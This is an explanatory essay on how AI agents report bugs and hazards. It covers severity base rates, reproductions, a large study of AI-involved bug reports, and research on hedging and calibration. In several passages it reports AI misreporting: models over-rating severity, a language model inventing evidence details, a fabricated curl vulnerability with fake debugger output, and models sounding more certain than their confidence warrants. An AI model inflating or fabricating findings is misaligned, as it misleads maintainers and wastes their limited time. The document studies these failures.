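Suppose an agent has 1,000 findings, of which 100 are truly High and 900 are milder, and it rates 90% of each kind correctly. It labels 90 of the 100 serious findings High, but it also gives that label to 90 of the 900 milder ones. Only half of the 180 findings it labels High are truly High.

This agent has no motive to exaggerate, and it is no more likely to overrate a mild problem than to underrate a serious one. It labels too many findings High because mild findings outnumber serious ones nine to one, which gives it more chances to overrate than to underrate. With the same accuracy, it would label the right number High if half of all findings were truly High, and too few if more than half were. If only ten of the 1,000 were truly High, it would label 108 findings High and be wrong about 99 of them.

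If the agent reports only the findings it labels High, the recipient never sees the other 820, of which it rated 810 correctly, so an agent that is right 90% of the time may seem right only half the time. For nine in ten of its High labels to be correct while it still catches 90 of the serious findings, it could mislabel only ten of the 900 milder ones as High, an error rate of about 1%. If it can't be that accurate, it should say that each finding it labels High has about a 50% chance of being that serious.

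The same arithmetic could account for Anthropic's figures from May. The model rated 27% of its candidate findings High or Critical, and reviewers upheld 62% of the ones they checked. An agent that was right 87.5% of the time about both severe and less severe findings would produce these figures if about 19% of the candidates were truly High or Critical. The reviewers didn't check a random sample, so this is only a rough illustration, but the May figures alone don't prove that the model tends to exaggerate.

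Rarity can't explain all the over-rating in *Narratives Mislead*. Low reports were rare in that study, so evenly spread errors should have led the models to rate too many reports Low. But when the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than ten reports Low, although 25 should have been. Those models must also have tended to rate severity too high.

Rarity has this effect on any kind of report because it follows from arithmetic. If few of the heaters that customers complain about are fire hazards, many of the complaints an agent marks as dangerous will be false alarms, even if the agent judges most complaints correctly.

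### Money, credit and habit

Some reporters have reasons to exaggerate. Curl's bounty paid twenty times as much for a critical flaw as for a low-severity one, and in the talk Brockmeier covered, Stenberg said this was "why every report is labeled critical". He added that an AI will make a problem "sound really horrible" if asked.

It is hard to tell how much bounties contribute. Curl continued to receive reports that overstated severity after it stopped paying for them. An audience member said the number of security reports to their project had increased by 600%, though it had never offered a bounty. That figure doesn't measure severity, but it shows that people also send reports for reasons other than money.

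One possible reason is public credit. According to the Little CMS maintainer, some people publish dramatic reports to build a reputation on GitHub. In one case, a malicious colour profile could make the library read a few bytes past the end of its input. The maintainer had already fixed the bug and considered it impossible to exploit, since at worst it made some programs quit with an error. Someone then copied it from the project's public changelog and presented it as a serious vulnerability, with a CVE. The maintainer is annoyed and may be wrong about the person's motives, but whoever gets a CVE published does gain something to show an employer.

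People can also exaggerate out of habit, without noticing. In April 2026 a security researcher published a list on sidechannels-pub.pages.dev of nine exaggerations from their own reports. It is one person's account of their own work and doesn't measure how often researchers do this. The list grew out of a report about a real flaw in a desktop application. The researcher had described the flaw as "remote code execution", although the attacker needed local access. The report also called the attack "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to do anything, but it worked only if the application was already in a particular state. The report began by assuring readers that none of its claims were speculative, although several were.

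Other entries in the catalogue include writing up evidence from memory, choosing a CVSS score that doesn't match the attack, and listing several categories of weakness to make a single bug look worse. The researcher had also counted features added to the demonstration as effects of the flaw. The newest habit was letting a language model write the evidence section. The model filled gaps with plausible details that weren't in the researcher's files.

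The researcher noticed the exaggerations only when rereading the report weeks later, and sent the company a toned-down version. The company still closed the case with the verdict "no security impact". The researcher believes the report had lost its credibility because of the exaggerated framing, though the company may have just thought the flaw was harmless. The researcher later scored the toned-down version against a checklist and found that it still contained claims that went beyond the evidence.

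An agent can pick up the same exaggerations from a user's instructions or from the reports it learned to imitate, even though no one pays it a bounty. Training that favours assertive text may reinforce them.

### Exaggeration and honest disagreement

The catalogue leaves out a related problem that its author calls scope mismatch, in which a reporter in good faith calls something a vulnerability that the maintainers consider "just a bug". The author notes that a maintainer sorting through reports often can't tell this apart from exaggeration.

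Experts disagree about severity even when they agree on the facts. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code had a flaw that stored copied responses in a file that other users of the same computer could read. The software company Red Hat scored the flaw 6.8 and NIST, the US agency that runs NVD, scored it 6.1, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-46406*. Red Hat rated the loss of confidentiality as high instead of low because the responses might contain passwords and other secrets, and neither organisation was exaggerating. In a study cited by Jafarikhah and colleagues, 68% of participants even changed their own CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again.

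One way to tell exaggeration from honest disagreement is to check whether the report includes the facts that count against its rating. If the reporter discloses that an attacker needs the root token but still rates the flaw Critical, the recipient can see why they disagree and apply their own definition. If the reporter omits this requirement, they may have missed it or hidden it, and the text alone seldom shows which. The evidence of deliberate exaggeration is stronger if the recipient points out the requirement and the reporter files the same rating again without answering.

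Agents can avoid some honest disagreements by reading the project's documentation before rating anything. Doing so could have ruled out three of the five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in the Mythos analysis of curl. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) mentions that the same analysis also listed bugs it had concluded were not vulnerabilities, so the model did distinguish between the two, but it drew the line in a different place than curl's maintainers do.

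## Whether a report must include a working reproduction

The people who fell for the Little CMS maintainer's trap could have found their mistake by trying to trigger the overflow. The attempt would have failed, and the maintainer would have had fewer messages to read. An agent can run the same kind of test before it reports a problem. Whether it must do so depends on what the test would prove, who can run it with less effort, and what it might damage.

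### The parts of a working reproduction

Suppose an agent notices that a program for reading spreadsheets crashes when it opens a damaged file. A working reproduction of the crash would consist of:

- the affected version, such as "release 3.8.2"
- the smallest input that causes the crash, perhaps a 12-byte file in place of the user's 40-megabyte one
- the exact command that opens the file
- the result the agent expected, in this case an error message about a damaged file
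- the actual result, including whatever the program printed as it crashed
- confirmation that the steps worked on a clean copy of the program

An agent that has worked on a program for hours may have changed a setting or edited the code, and the crash may depend on that change. The agent should therefore download a clean copy and follow its own written steps. It should also run the same command on an undamaged file. If the program crashes on that file too, the damage isn't the cause.

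*Security bugs*, the reporting rules for the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), requires most of these parts. It rejects "latest mainline" as a version because what that refers to changes. It also rules out reproductions supplied only as compiled programs. Readable source code lets recipients see what a stranger's program does before they run it.

Some security researchers use "proof of concept" to mean a reproduction in this sense, while others use it to mean an exploit, a program that uses the fault to do something an attacker would want. An agent can often show that a fault exists without building an exploit.

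### Why the agent should do the testing

In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg argues that a reporter who omits the reproduction makes the maintainers create it themselves. They need it first to understand the fault and then as the basis of a test for the fix.

The agent can usually reproduce a fault with less work than a volunteer can, because it already has the program and the suspicious code in front of it, while the volunteer has to start from the beginning. Suppose an agent suspects 100 faults, of which 40 are real, and a maintainer needs two hours to check an untested report. Checking all 100 would take the maintainer 200 hours. Now suppose the agent tests them first, and its tests trigger 36 of the 40 real faults and none of the others. If a working reproduction cuts the checking time to half an hour, the maintainer can confirm those 36 in 18 hours.

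The tests also lower the chance that the other 64 suspicions are real. Each had a 40% chance before testing, but only a 6% chance after a test failed to reproduce the problem. Only four of the 64 are real, so the maintainer would spend 32 hours on them for every fault found. A recipient therefore needs to know whether the agent tried to reproduce a problem and failed, or never tried.

A reproduction is also harder to fake than a description, provided the recipient runs it. The invented HTTP/3 flaw reported to curl came with a demonstration and debugger output, so an attachment alone doesn't prove the flaw is real. Nextcloud, a file-sharing project, accepts only reports that the reporter has verified by hand and can prove with screenshots, according to heise online's *Due to AI*. Screenshots are weaker evidence than a script because an agent could fabricate them as easily as debugger output.

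Testing can also make the severity rating more accurate, because an agent that has to set up an attack's preconditions itself is less likely to overlook them. Claude would have had to set them up to test the attack on a running copy of Temporal.

### A study of 120,918 bug reports

The largest study of how AI affects bug reports, published by Liu and colleagues in November 2026, offers some evidence on whether reproductions help. They picked 100 projects at random from 376 popular, active ones on GitHub, added the Linux kernel, and examined bug reports from January 2024 to September 2026. A language model labelled each report's use of AI, its contents and the maintainers' verdict. A second model labelled them again, and three reviewers settled the disagreements. The study would have missed mistakes that both models made and any use of AI that nobody mentioned.

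AI played a part in 3,000 of the reports. In 2,508 of them, which the study calls AI-assisted, a person ran into the fault and AI helped to investigate or describe it. In 396, AI found the fault first, and almost all of these AI-discovered reports date from 2026. Maintainers suspected AI in the remaining 96 but couldn't confirm it.

| | AI-assisted | AI-discovered | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
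| Number of reports | 2,508 | 396 | 117,918 |
| Fault found in normal use | 70% | 14% | 66% |
| Fault found by reading code | 7% | 52% | 6% |
| Reproduction steps missing | 26% | 19% | 38% |
| Maintainers confirmed the fault | 32% | 26% | 29% |
| No clear verdict | 47% | 62% | 43% |
| Confirmed, among reports with a verdict | 61% | 68% | 51% |

The last row overstates how well AI-involved reports do, because they are concentrated in certain projects and recent months. When Liu and colleagues compared reports from the same project and quarter, they found no significant difference on that measure between reports with and without AI.

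They then examined which uses of AI were associated with confirmed faults, using the 68,773 reports that had a clear verdict. The odds of confirmation are the chance that maintainers confirm the fault divided by the chance that they reject it. Reports in which AI helped with reproduction and testing had 2.25 times the odds of other reports, after adjusting for differences such as project, quarter and how the reporter found the fault. If the other reports had an even chance of confirmation, these would have a 69% chance. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 4.38, or 54% to 81% in the same example. Help with diagnosis had an odds ratio of 1.42. Help with writing the report had a ratio of 1.05, which isn't significantly different from no association.

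The 2.25 doesn't compare reports with and without a reproduction, because the comparison group includes reports with reproductions that people made without AI. It also rests mainly on AI-assisted reports, of which only about 265 mention AI helping with reproduction or testing. In a second, more direct analysis, reports without reproduction steps had 0.83 times the odds of reports with them, so including the steps went with odds about 1.2 times as high. Naming the affected component went with odds about 1.5 times as high, so knowing where to look may matter at least as much to maintainers. All these figures concern whether a fault is real, not how severe it is.

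### Why the odds don't prove that reproductions help

Careful reporters probably test their findings more often than careless ones, and they are also more likely to be right for other reasons, such as having read the documentation. Faults that are easier to trigger are also easier to confirm, no matter who tests them.

Testing also affects which reports get filed, because a reporter who tries to trigger a fault and fails may decide not to report it. The reports with reproductions are the ones where the attempt succeeded. This helps maintainers by filtering out false reports, but it doesn't make any particular report more likely to be true.

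The verdicts depend partly on whether maintainers can reproduce the fault. Maintainers sometimes reject a report because they can't, even though the fault may be real. They leave other reports undecided, and the analysis excludes those.

An agent's developer could get better evidence with an experiment. When the agent reports minor faults it has already reproduced, it could attach the reproduction to a random half of the reports and offer it on request in the rest. Comparing verdicts and checking time between the two groups would show how attaching the reproduction affects them.

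### How maintainers treated AI's reproductions

Liu and colleagues found only 34 reproductions that reporters said AI had made. Maintainers used 13, asked for more information about another 13 and rejected 8. The rejection rate was 23.5%, compared with 5.1% for other reproductions. With so few cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 40%, but even 12% would be more than double the rate for other reproductions.

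Maintainers rejected 59% of the technical claims that AI wrote, such as explanations of a fault's cause. AI's reproductions failed more often than people's, but they were much more reliable than its explanations.

Even a complete report may get no answer. AI-discovered reports were more likely than other reports to contain reproduction steps, but fewer than 20% received any reply from a maintainer within 30 days. Maintainers closed 160 of the AI-discovered reports within 90 days. They closed 96 of these without a clear verdict, and 71 of those 96 without a comment. Liu and colleagues suspect that maintainers have little incentive to investigate when no user has run into the fault and no person is there to answer questions.

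The researchers also followed their own advice and filed 53 reports of faults that AI had found. Each report named the tested version and component and included a minimal reproduction, the commands to run it and the resulting error trace. Colleagues reviewed the findings before submission. Maintainers confirmed 37, rejected two and hadn't reached a clear verdict on the other 14.

Liu and colleagues compare their 70% confirmation rate with 26% for the AI-discovered reports in their data. But all 53 faults came from fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered inputs until something goes wrong. Fuzzing produces a triggering input automatically, while most AI-discovered reports in the study began with reading the code. Among reports with a verdict, 73% of the fuzzing reports in the study were confirmed, against 95% of the researchers' own. That is still a clear improvement,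 but some of the researchers build fuzzing tools, and nobody filed a matching set of reports without the reproductions or the review.

### What a reproduction leaves open

A reproduction proves that a fault occurs under the test conditions, but not that an attacker could create those conditions, that the result would matter, or that the agent has understood the cause.

When a tester fuzzes a code library, for example, the conditions of the reproduction can mislead. A library can't run by itself, so the tester writes a small program, called a harness, that passes inputs to its functions. If the harness uses the library in a way the documentation forbids, the library may crash every time, even though the mistake is in the harness. Liu and colleagues' reviewers looked for this kind of misuse before submitting anything. curl's disclosure policy says that a crash caused by such misuse probably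 isn't a security problem.

Agents also sometimes test the wrong program. CNCF has received demonstrations that copy code out of a project and attack the copy, which is easier than attacking the application. CNCF treats this as a hint that the application isn't vulnerable, perhaps because another part of it blocks the attack.

Two of the 53 reports were rejected, and one of those described failures that occurred only with sanitizers on. Sanitizers are tools that watch how a program uses memory and stop it at the first violation. Without them, the program may keep running. The violation is sometimes harmless, but it can also silently damage or expose data, so the agent shouldn't ignore all such failures. It should rerun the test on a copy of the program without sanitizers and report both results.

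A fault can also be real and reachable but still minor. If a malicious server can crash curl but do nothing worse, the maintainers usually do not call the bug a vulnerability, because such a server can already cause trouble by stalling or sending enormous amounts of data. So an agent could reproduce the crash and still be wrong to rate it High.

A report's explanation can be wrong even when the fault is real. Maintainers rejected or corrected 33% of the technical claims and 34% of the proposed fixes in reports they confirmed, whether or not AI was involved. An agent that has reproduced a crash can be confident that the crash happens, but it needs separate evidence for its explanation of the cause.

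### When an agent can report without one

Some mistakes are obvious from the code. In March 2026 someone told the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that Claude had noticed a backwards check. According to a comment, a function should return an error if either of two inputs was missing, but the code continued if either was present. A maintainer agreed and promised a fix and a test. For a mistake like this, the agent can quote the contradictory lines instead of including a reproduction. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, a set of instructions for AI tools, likewise asks for an attempted reproduction only when a bug isn't trivial.

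#### Testing would do harm or lacks permission

Suppose an agent is booking a medical appointment and notices that the web address of its user's record ends in a patient number. Changing the number might bring up somebody else's record. The agent shouldn't try it, because a successful test would breach that patient's privacy. It can send the clinic the format of the address, explain its suspicion and say that it tried no other number. The clinic can check within minutes using two test accounts.

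Companies that invite security testing set similar limits. Google asks researchers in its open-source programme to test locally where possible and not to overload its services. Anthropic's bounty terms forbid exploiting a flaw further than is needed to prove it exists, or attacking accounts that aren't the researcher's own. An agent should test its own copy of the software if it can install one. Otherwise, it can give the version number, any published warning about that version and whatever it observed in normal use.

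#### The fault comes and goes

If a fault appears once in every 50 runs, a maintainer who follows the steps ten times has only an 18% chance of seeing it:

P(at least one failure in n runs) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault appears in 2% of runs, it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The agent should therefore report how many times it ran the test and how many times the fault appeared, for example "6 crashes in 300 runs", and supply a script that repeats the test automatically. It should also attach logs from both failed and successful runs, since a difference in timing or memory use may reveal the cause.

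The kernel's security rules state that an issue nobody can reproduce isn't exploitable and therefore isn't a security bug. That seems too strong when the only evidence is that some attempts have failed. If an attack works once in 10,000 attempts, a maintainer who tries it 100 times has a 1% chance of seeing it succeed, while an attacker who tries it 50,000 times has a 99% chance. The kernel's separate requirements for AI assistants are more flexible, because they accept "the reproducer or its status".

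#### The danger is immediate

The file server from the discussion of urgency, where a takeover would cost $200,000, shows when testing should wait. Before criminals start using the flaw, the expected loss is about $4 an hour, so four hours of testing add roughly $17 to it. Once attacks begin, the expected loss is $250 an hour, and the same four hours add $1,000. If the company can act at once, the agent should report immediately and send the reproduction later.

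Evidence of the attack, such as server logs and the time and source addresses of each suspicious request, can temporarily replace the reproduction. Anthropic's disclosure policy similarly exempts flaws that attackers are already using from the company's usual pacing, and sets a target of publishing their details within seven days.

In the gas example, nobody should test for a leak by switching on a light, so the tenant's account of the smell has to serve as the evidence.

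#### The problem isn't in software

Some problems outside software are easy to reproduce. For example, an agent that believes an invoice is wrong can show the arithmetic. The scorched heater's fault is harder to reproduce because plugging the heater in again could start a fire, and the customer has only one.

The agent can instead send the original photographs, the model and batch numbers, the date of purchase and an account of how the customer used the heater, including whether it was plugged into an extension lead. It should keep what the customer saw separate from what the customer concluded. It should also ask the customer to unplug the heater and keep it, because the manufacturer can examine the plug and test other heaters from the same batch. This evidence proves less than a reproduction would, since a loose wall socket might have left the same marks, but it lets the manufacturer do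 a proper test safely.

A suspicious payment can't be repeated either. The agent can supply the transaction records and list any innocent explanations it has ruled out. In all these cases it should also state what it didn't test.

### What recipients ask for

Most of the recipients in this table want a reproduction, but they differ in how they treat reports without one. The last row shows what Anthropic promises about the reports it sends to others.

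| Recipient or sender | Reproduction | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Required, though an AI assistant may give its status | A person sends the report and answers questions |
| curl | Not required by the policy, but requested in Stenberg's guide | The reporter explains the problem in their "own human voice" |
| CNCF | Low priority without one | A person reviews everything and follows up |
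| Google, 2025 rules | A proof of concept that works on a recent build | None specified |
| Nextcloud | Screenshots | The reporter verifies the problem by hand |
| Anthropic, bounty | A working proof of concept | The reporter validates every finding |
| Anthropic, reports it sends | Not promised | A researcher generally confirms the finding |

The kernel's developers treat every bug found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, often on the same day. The reporter must have a tested reproduction but shouldn't post it, since attackers could read it too. Instead, the reporter only mentions that it exists, and maintainers can ask for it privately. An agent should therefore make a reproduction and offer it, but doesn't always have to attach it.

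Google's experience suggests that asking for proof isn't enough to keep out invalid reports. In 2025, Google already asked for a proof of concept in reports to its open-source programme. In March 2026 it announced it would require "higher-quality proof", such as a reproduction in OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source projects, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). On 1 October it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the programme. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, quotes the company as saying that "the vast majority" of the automated submissions weren't valid. Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

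Google hasn't published how many of those submissions contained a reproduction, so the submitters may have ignored the rule. But somebody still has to open each report and run what it contains. A project could automate this in an isolated environment and return any report whose reproduction does nothing. CNCF suggests that maintainers use AI for this kind of triage, including fully reproducing the flaw. Such a system would reject fabrications with little effort, but a person would still have to recognise a faulty harness or a harmless crash.

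Anthropic holds the reports it receives to a stricter standard than it commits to meeting in the reports it sends. Its bounty programme may close theoretical reports written by AI and doesn't pay for issues it can't reproduce. Under its own disclosure policy, Anthropic offers a candidate patch when its tools produce one, but doesn't commit to including a reproduction. The outside firms do reproduce the findings they review, but most of the reports in Anthropic's November count skipped that step. Anthropic could reasonably hold its own reports to the standard in its bounty terms, except when maintainers ask for unchecked findings.

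### Human review before sending

The kernel's instructions allow an AI assistant to find a bug, reproduce it, write a fix and judge whether it is a vulnerability, but the assistant must leave the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself". Liu and colleagues recommend keeping a finding as a draft until someone has verified its main claim, and then having that person answer the maintainers' questions. CNCF adds that if a flaw isn't important enough for the reporter to follow up personally, it probably isn't worth the maintainer's time either.

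Review by more AI isn't an obvious substitute for a working reproduction. In January 2026 the project Browser-use, which lets AI agents operate a web browser, received a report listing ten findings from a tool that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the report, a "multi-agent review" had already removed 23.1% of the false positives. The report marked one attack scenario as "Validated", but the attack depended on controlling a web address that was fixed in the code. A project member replied that the findings weren't accurate. Models have improved since then, but a reviewing agent that accepts the first agent's assumptions will still approve its mistakes.

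Human reviewers can make the same error, particularly if they have hundreds of reports to approve and read only the agent's account. Nobody has measured how much human review adds by itself, because Liu and colleagues combined it with fuzzing and careful reproduction for their 53 reports. A reviewer should at least run the reproduction from the written steps on a different machine and check the project's documentation for whether the behaviour is intended. If they do this before looking at the agent's severity rating, they can also judge for themselves how bad the problem is.

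## How to word doubt in a report

After testing a problem, the agent has to say which questions are still open without making its test results sound doubtful. It does this with hedges, words such as "probably" or "we could not confirm" that express less confidence in a claim.

### Hedges that help the reader and hedges that protect the writer

A report could express doubt about the scorched heater by saying "This may potentially represent a safety issue and should be independently verified." It could also say "We can't tell whether a loose wall socket caused the marks. Testing a second heater from the same batch would help to settle it." The first wording protects the writer because it will be correct whether the heater turns out to be dangerous or harmless. The second names the doubtful claim, gives the rival explanation and suggests what to do next.

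One way to spot a blanket hedge is to ask whether the sentence would fit just as well in a report about something else. A notice that an AI wrote the message would fit in any report. It is worth including once because recipients want to know, but it doesn't help the safety desk decide anything about this heater.

Blanket hedges also hide which reports are more likely to be right. Suppose an agent sends 100 reports, of which 50 describe real problems, and calls every one "possible". A maintainer with time to read 40 will find about 20 real problems. If the agent instead marks 40 reports as about 90% certain and the other 60 as about 23% certain, and both figures are right, the maintainer can read the 40 likelier ones and find about 36.

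### A separate doubt for each claim

An agent is usually surer of some claims than of others, so it needs separate wording for its doubts about whether the problem exists, what causes it, how bad it is and what one might call its reach, meaning who can set it off in practice and which systems it affects. For the spreadsheet program that crashes on a damaged file, the agent could write:

| Claim | Wording | What would settle it |
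|---|---|---|
| Existence | "The program crashed in 20 of 20 runs on release 3.8.2." | Already settled for that release |
| Cause | "Probably a missing length check. We read the code but haven't tested a fix." | Adding the check and opening the file again |
| Reach | "We don't know whether the web version opens files with the same code." | An answer from someone who knows the web version |
| Severity | "A crash is the worst we have seen. We haven't shown that an attacker could do more." | Expert analysis of the crash |

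Sometimes the most worrying outcome depends on several uncertain conditions. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the web version has the fault and, if it does, a 10% chance that an attacker could run code on the web server. The chance of both is 5%. The agent should state that figure, because otherwise the recipient has to work it out from two hedges in different paragraphs.

### When the text contradicts the label

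Careful wording in the text doesn't make up for an inflated label, because recipients often use the label to decide what to read first. If an agent believes a problem has a 90% chance of being Medium and a 10% chance of being Critical, it should label the problem Medium and mention the 10% chance. Labeling it Critical and explaining the doubt in the fourth paragraph puts the report ahead of reports about problems that are definitely High.

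A real advisory has a milder form of this fault. OpenTelemetry-Go is a free library that programs use to send data about their own performance to a server called a collector. Until April 2026 it read the collector's entire reply into memory, whatever its size, so a malicious collector could exhaust the program's memory. OSV's *GHSA-w8rr-5gcm-pp58* (2026), the advisory for this flaw (CVE-2026-39882), gives "HIGH" under the heading "severity", followed by two unusually helpful sentences. The first begins "not claiming" and disclaims a remote attack on "every default deployment". The second begins "claiming" and limits the danger to programs that send data to an untrusted collector, or over a network where an attacker could realistically intercept the connection.

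Those limits fit a Medium rating better than a High one. The advisory's official score is 5.3 (Medium), which assumes the attack is complex and possible only from a neighbouring network. Under the CVSS 3.1 formula, the same damage would score 7.5 (High) if anyone on the internet could easily cause it, which is close to what the advisory says it isn't claiming. With only one of the two restrictions, the score would still be Medium, at 5.9 for a complex attack or 6.5 for one that requires a neighbouring network.

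The High rating is defensible. Raters using CVSS 3.1 are supposed to assume that the software is set up in whatever way the attack requires, so a rater could assume the hostile collector and arrive at 7.5. But a reader who sees only "HIGH" can't tell that the rating depends on this assumption. An agent could make this clear by writing "Medium, or High if you send data to a collector you don't control".

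The advisory also mixes an observation with an inference. It says in one sentence that a malicious collector "can crash the process" and in another that it "can potentially crash" it. The demonstration's expected output shows memory use, not a crash. A reply of about 34 megabytes raised memory use to 118 megabytes, while the same reply to a corrected copy of the library used only half a megabyte. We can safely infer that a large enough reply would crash the program, since nothing limits the size, but the advisory could have stated the measurement and the inference separately.

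A severity rating doesn't show how soon anyone should act. MITRE's *CVE-2026-39882* (2026) includes a CISA assessment from 9 April, which found no known exploitation, no way to automate the attack, and partial control for the attacker. Under the deadlines CISA introduced in June, an agency would have 60 days to fix such a flaw on a system reachable from the internet, and could wait for the next major upgrade on any other system.

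### What readers take "likely" to mean

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible for the estimate, meant odds of about 65/35 in favour of an attack. A State Department official who read it assumed the odds were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20/80 to 80/20.

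Kent told this story in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed giving such words fixed meanings. "Probable" would mean about 75%, give or take 12 percentage points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take six. The current US standard for intelligence analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, does something similar:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
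| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive also prohibits analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because the probability concerns the event, while the confidence level concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgement. An agent could follow this rule by writing "There is roughly an even chance that the heater caused the marks. We have low confidence in this estimate because it rests on one photograph."

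A published table doesn't help much if readers don't use it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a similar one, in which "very likely" means a probability above 90%. In an experiment published in 2009, David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's reports and estimate the probabilities they conveyed. People read the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Their estimates were closer to the intended meaning, and varied less from person to person, when the sentence itself included the numbers, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu's team found the same pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries and 17 languages.

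Misread probability words distort severity claims in particular, because the worst outcomes in a report are often the least probable. If people read "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the agent meant, they will overestimate the danger. Writing "very unlikely (about 5%)" is safer, and it also lets someone check the agent's calibration later.

### How well models' words match their confidence

People can only learn what an agent means by "probably" if the agent uses the word consistently. Researchers test this by comparing how certain a model's text sounds with how confident the model is. They usually estimate confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the answers agree. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) calls a response faithfully hedged when the gap between how certain it sounds and how confident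 the model is is small on average. A faithful response can still be wrong, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is being faithful when it sounds certain.

Recent models don't match their wording to their confidence well. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, scored this match on ten sets of questions, where 1 is perfect. Even with prompts designed to help, GPT-5 scored 0.61, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70. A model whose confidence was spread evenly from 0 to 1 would score about 0.75 if it sounded exactly half sure about everything. Special training raised a much smaller model's score from 0.60 to 0.82.

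A model might still be useful if it used each phrase consistently, even with its own meaning. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this. They averaged a model's confidence when it used a phrase such as "I think" in one set of questions, then checked how well that average predicted its confidence when it used the phrase again. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on similar questions and by 0.26 on a different kind of task. A maintainer who has learned what an agent means by "probably" in crash reports therefore can't assume it means the same in a report about a gas smell.

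The models seemed to rank phrases in a fairly stable order from less to more confident, but much of that stability came from counting "no hedge" as one of the phrases. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings on different tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Readers could therefore infer something about these models' confidence from whether they hedged, but much less from which hedge they chose.

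Models that reason at length before answering have the same problem. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 63% of a set of mathematics olympiad problems correctly, but only 6% of a set of very hard expert questions. Its reasoning sounded almost as sure on the expert questions, scoring 0.68 for decisiveness against 0.83 on the olympiad problems. Prompts that had improved other models' hedging mostly did not help. Three ways of estimating the models' confidence also gave substantially different results for the same text, so all scores of this kind are somewhat uncertain.

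Better wording can't add information that the model lacks. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), in most published studies of factual questions, the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 70 to 85% of the time. In the paper's example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to cut its errors to 5%.

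These studies mostly use quiz and exam questions, and none of them tests problem reports. An agent reporting a crash has an advantage over a model answering trivia because it can describe what it did. A report such as "crashed in 20 of 20 runs" doesn't depend on how confident the model feels. When the agent has to estimate, it seems better for it to give a number first and then choose the word from a fixed table than to pick whichever phrase sounds natural.

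### How wording changes what readers do

Readers respond strongly to hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how often people relied on an AI's answer depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Opening phrase | People who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
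| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may therefore be due to chance, but the difference between 4% and 96% can't be.

Assertive wording is dangerous when the model's accuracy doesn't justify it. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) describes an experiment in which bilingual volunteers saw difficult geography questions and the first few words of an AI's answer. They relied on strongly worded answers about 65% of the time. In a separate test on exam questions, 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, as were 49% of those from a small Llama model. Both models are now old, but readers' behaviour may not have changed as much.

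In the same study, people tended to rely on a plain statement even more than on one with "definitely" in it, so an agent that leaves out a hedge is already making a strong claim. Bilingual participants were also more willing to rely on hedged answers in Japanese than in English. An agent that translates "I think" word for word may convey a different amount of doubt, which is another reason to include the number.

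Confident wording also makes people less likely to notice mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text. Most of the explanations contained a deliberate flaw. People reported an error in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The wording made no clear difference to how much they agreed with or trusted the AI.

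Whether people noticed a flaw depended more on the kind of flaw than on the tone. They noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of omissions, where the explanation skipped a necessary step. A missing precondition is also an omission, so if an agent doesn't mention that an attacker needs an account, the recipient may well not notice the gap, even if the rest of the report is worded modestly.

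Hedging helps only if it matches the agent's actual doubts. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read an AI's explanations and estimated the chance that its answers were right. They overestimated its accuracy when they read its usual explanations. When the wording matched the model's confidence, their estimates were more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate, so an agent can overstate its case by writing too much.

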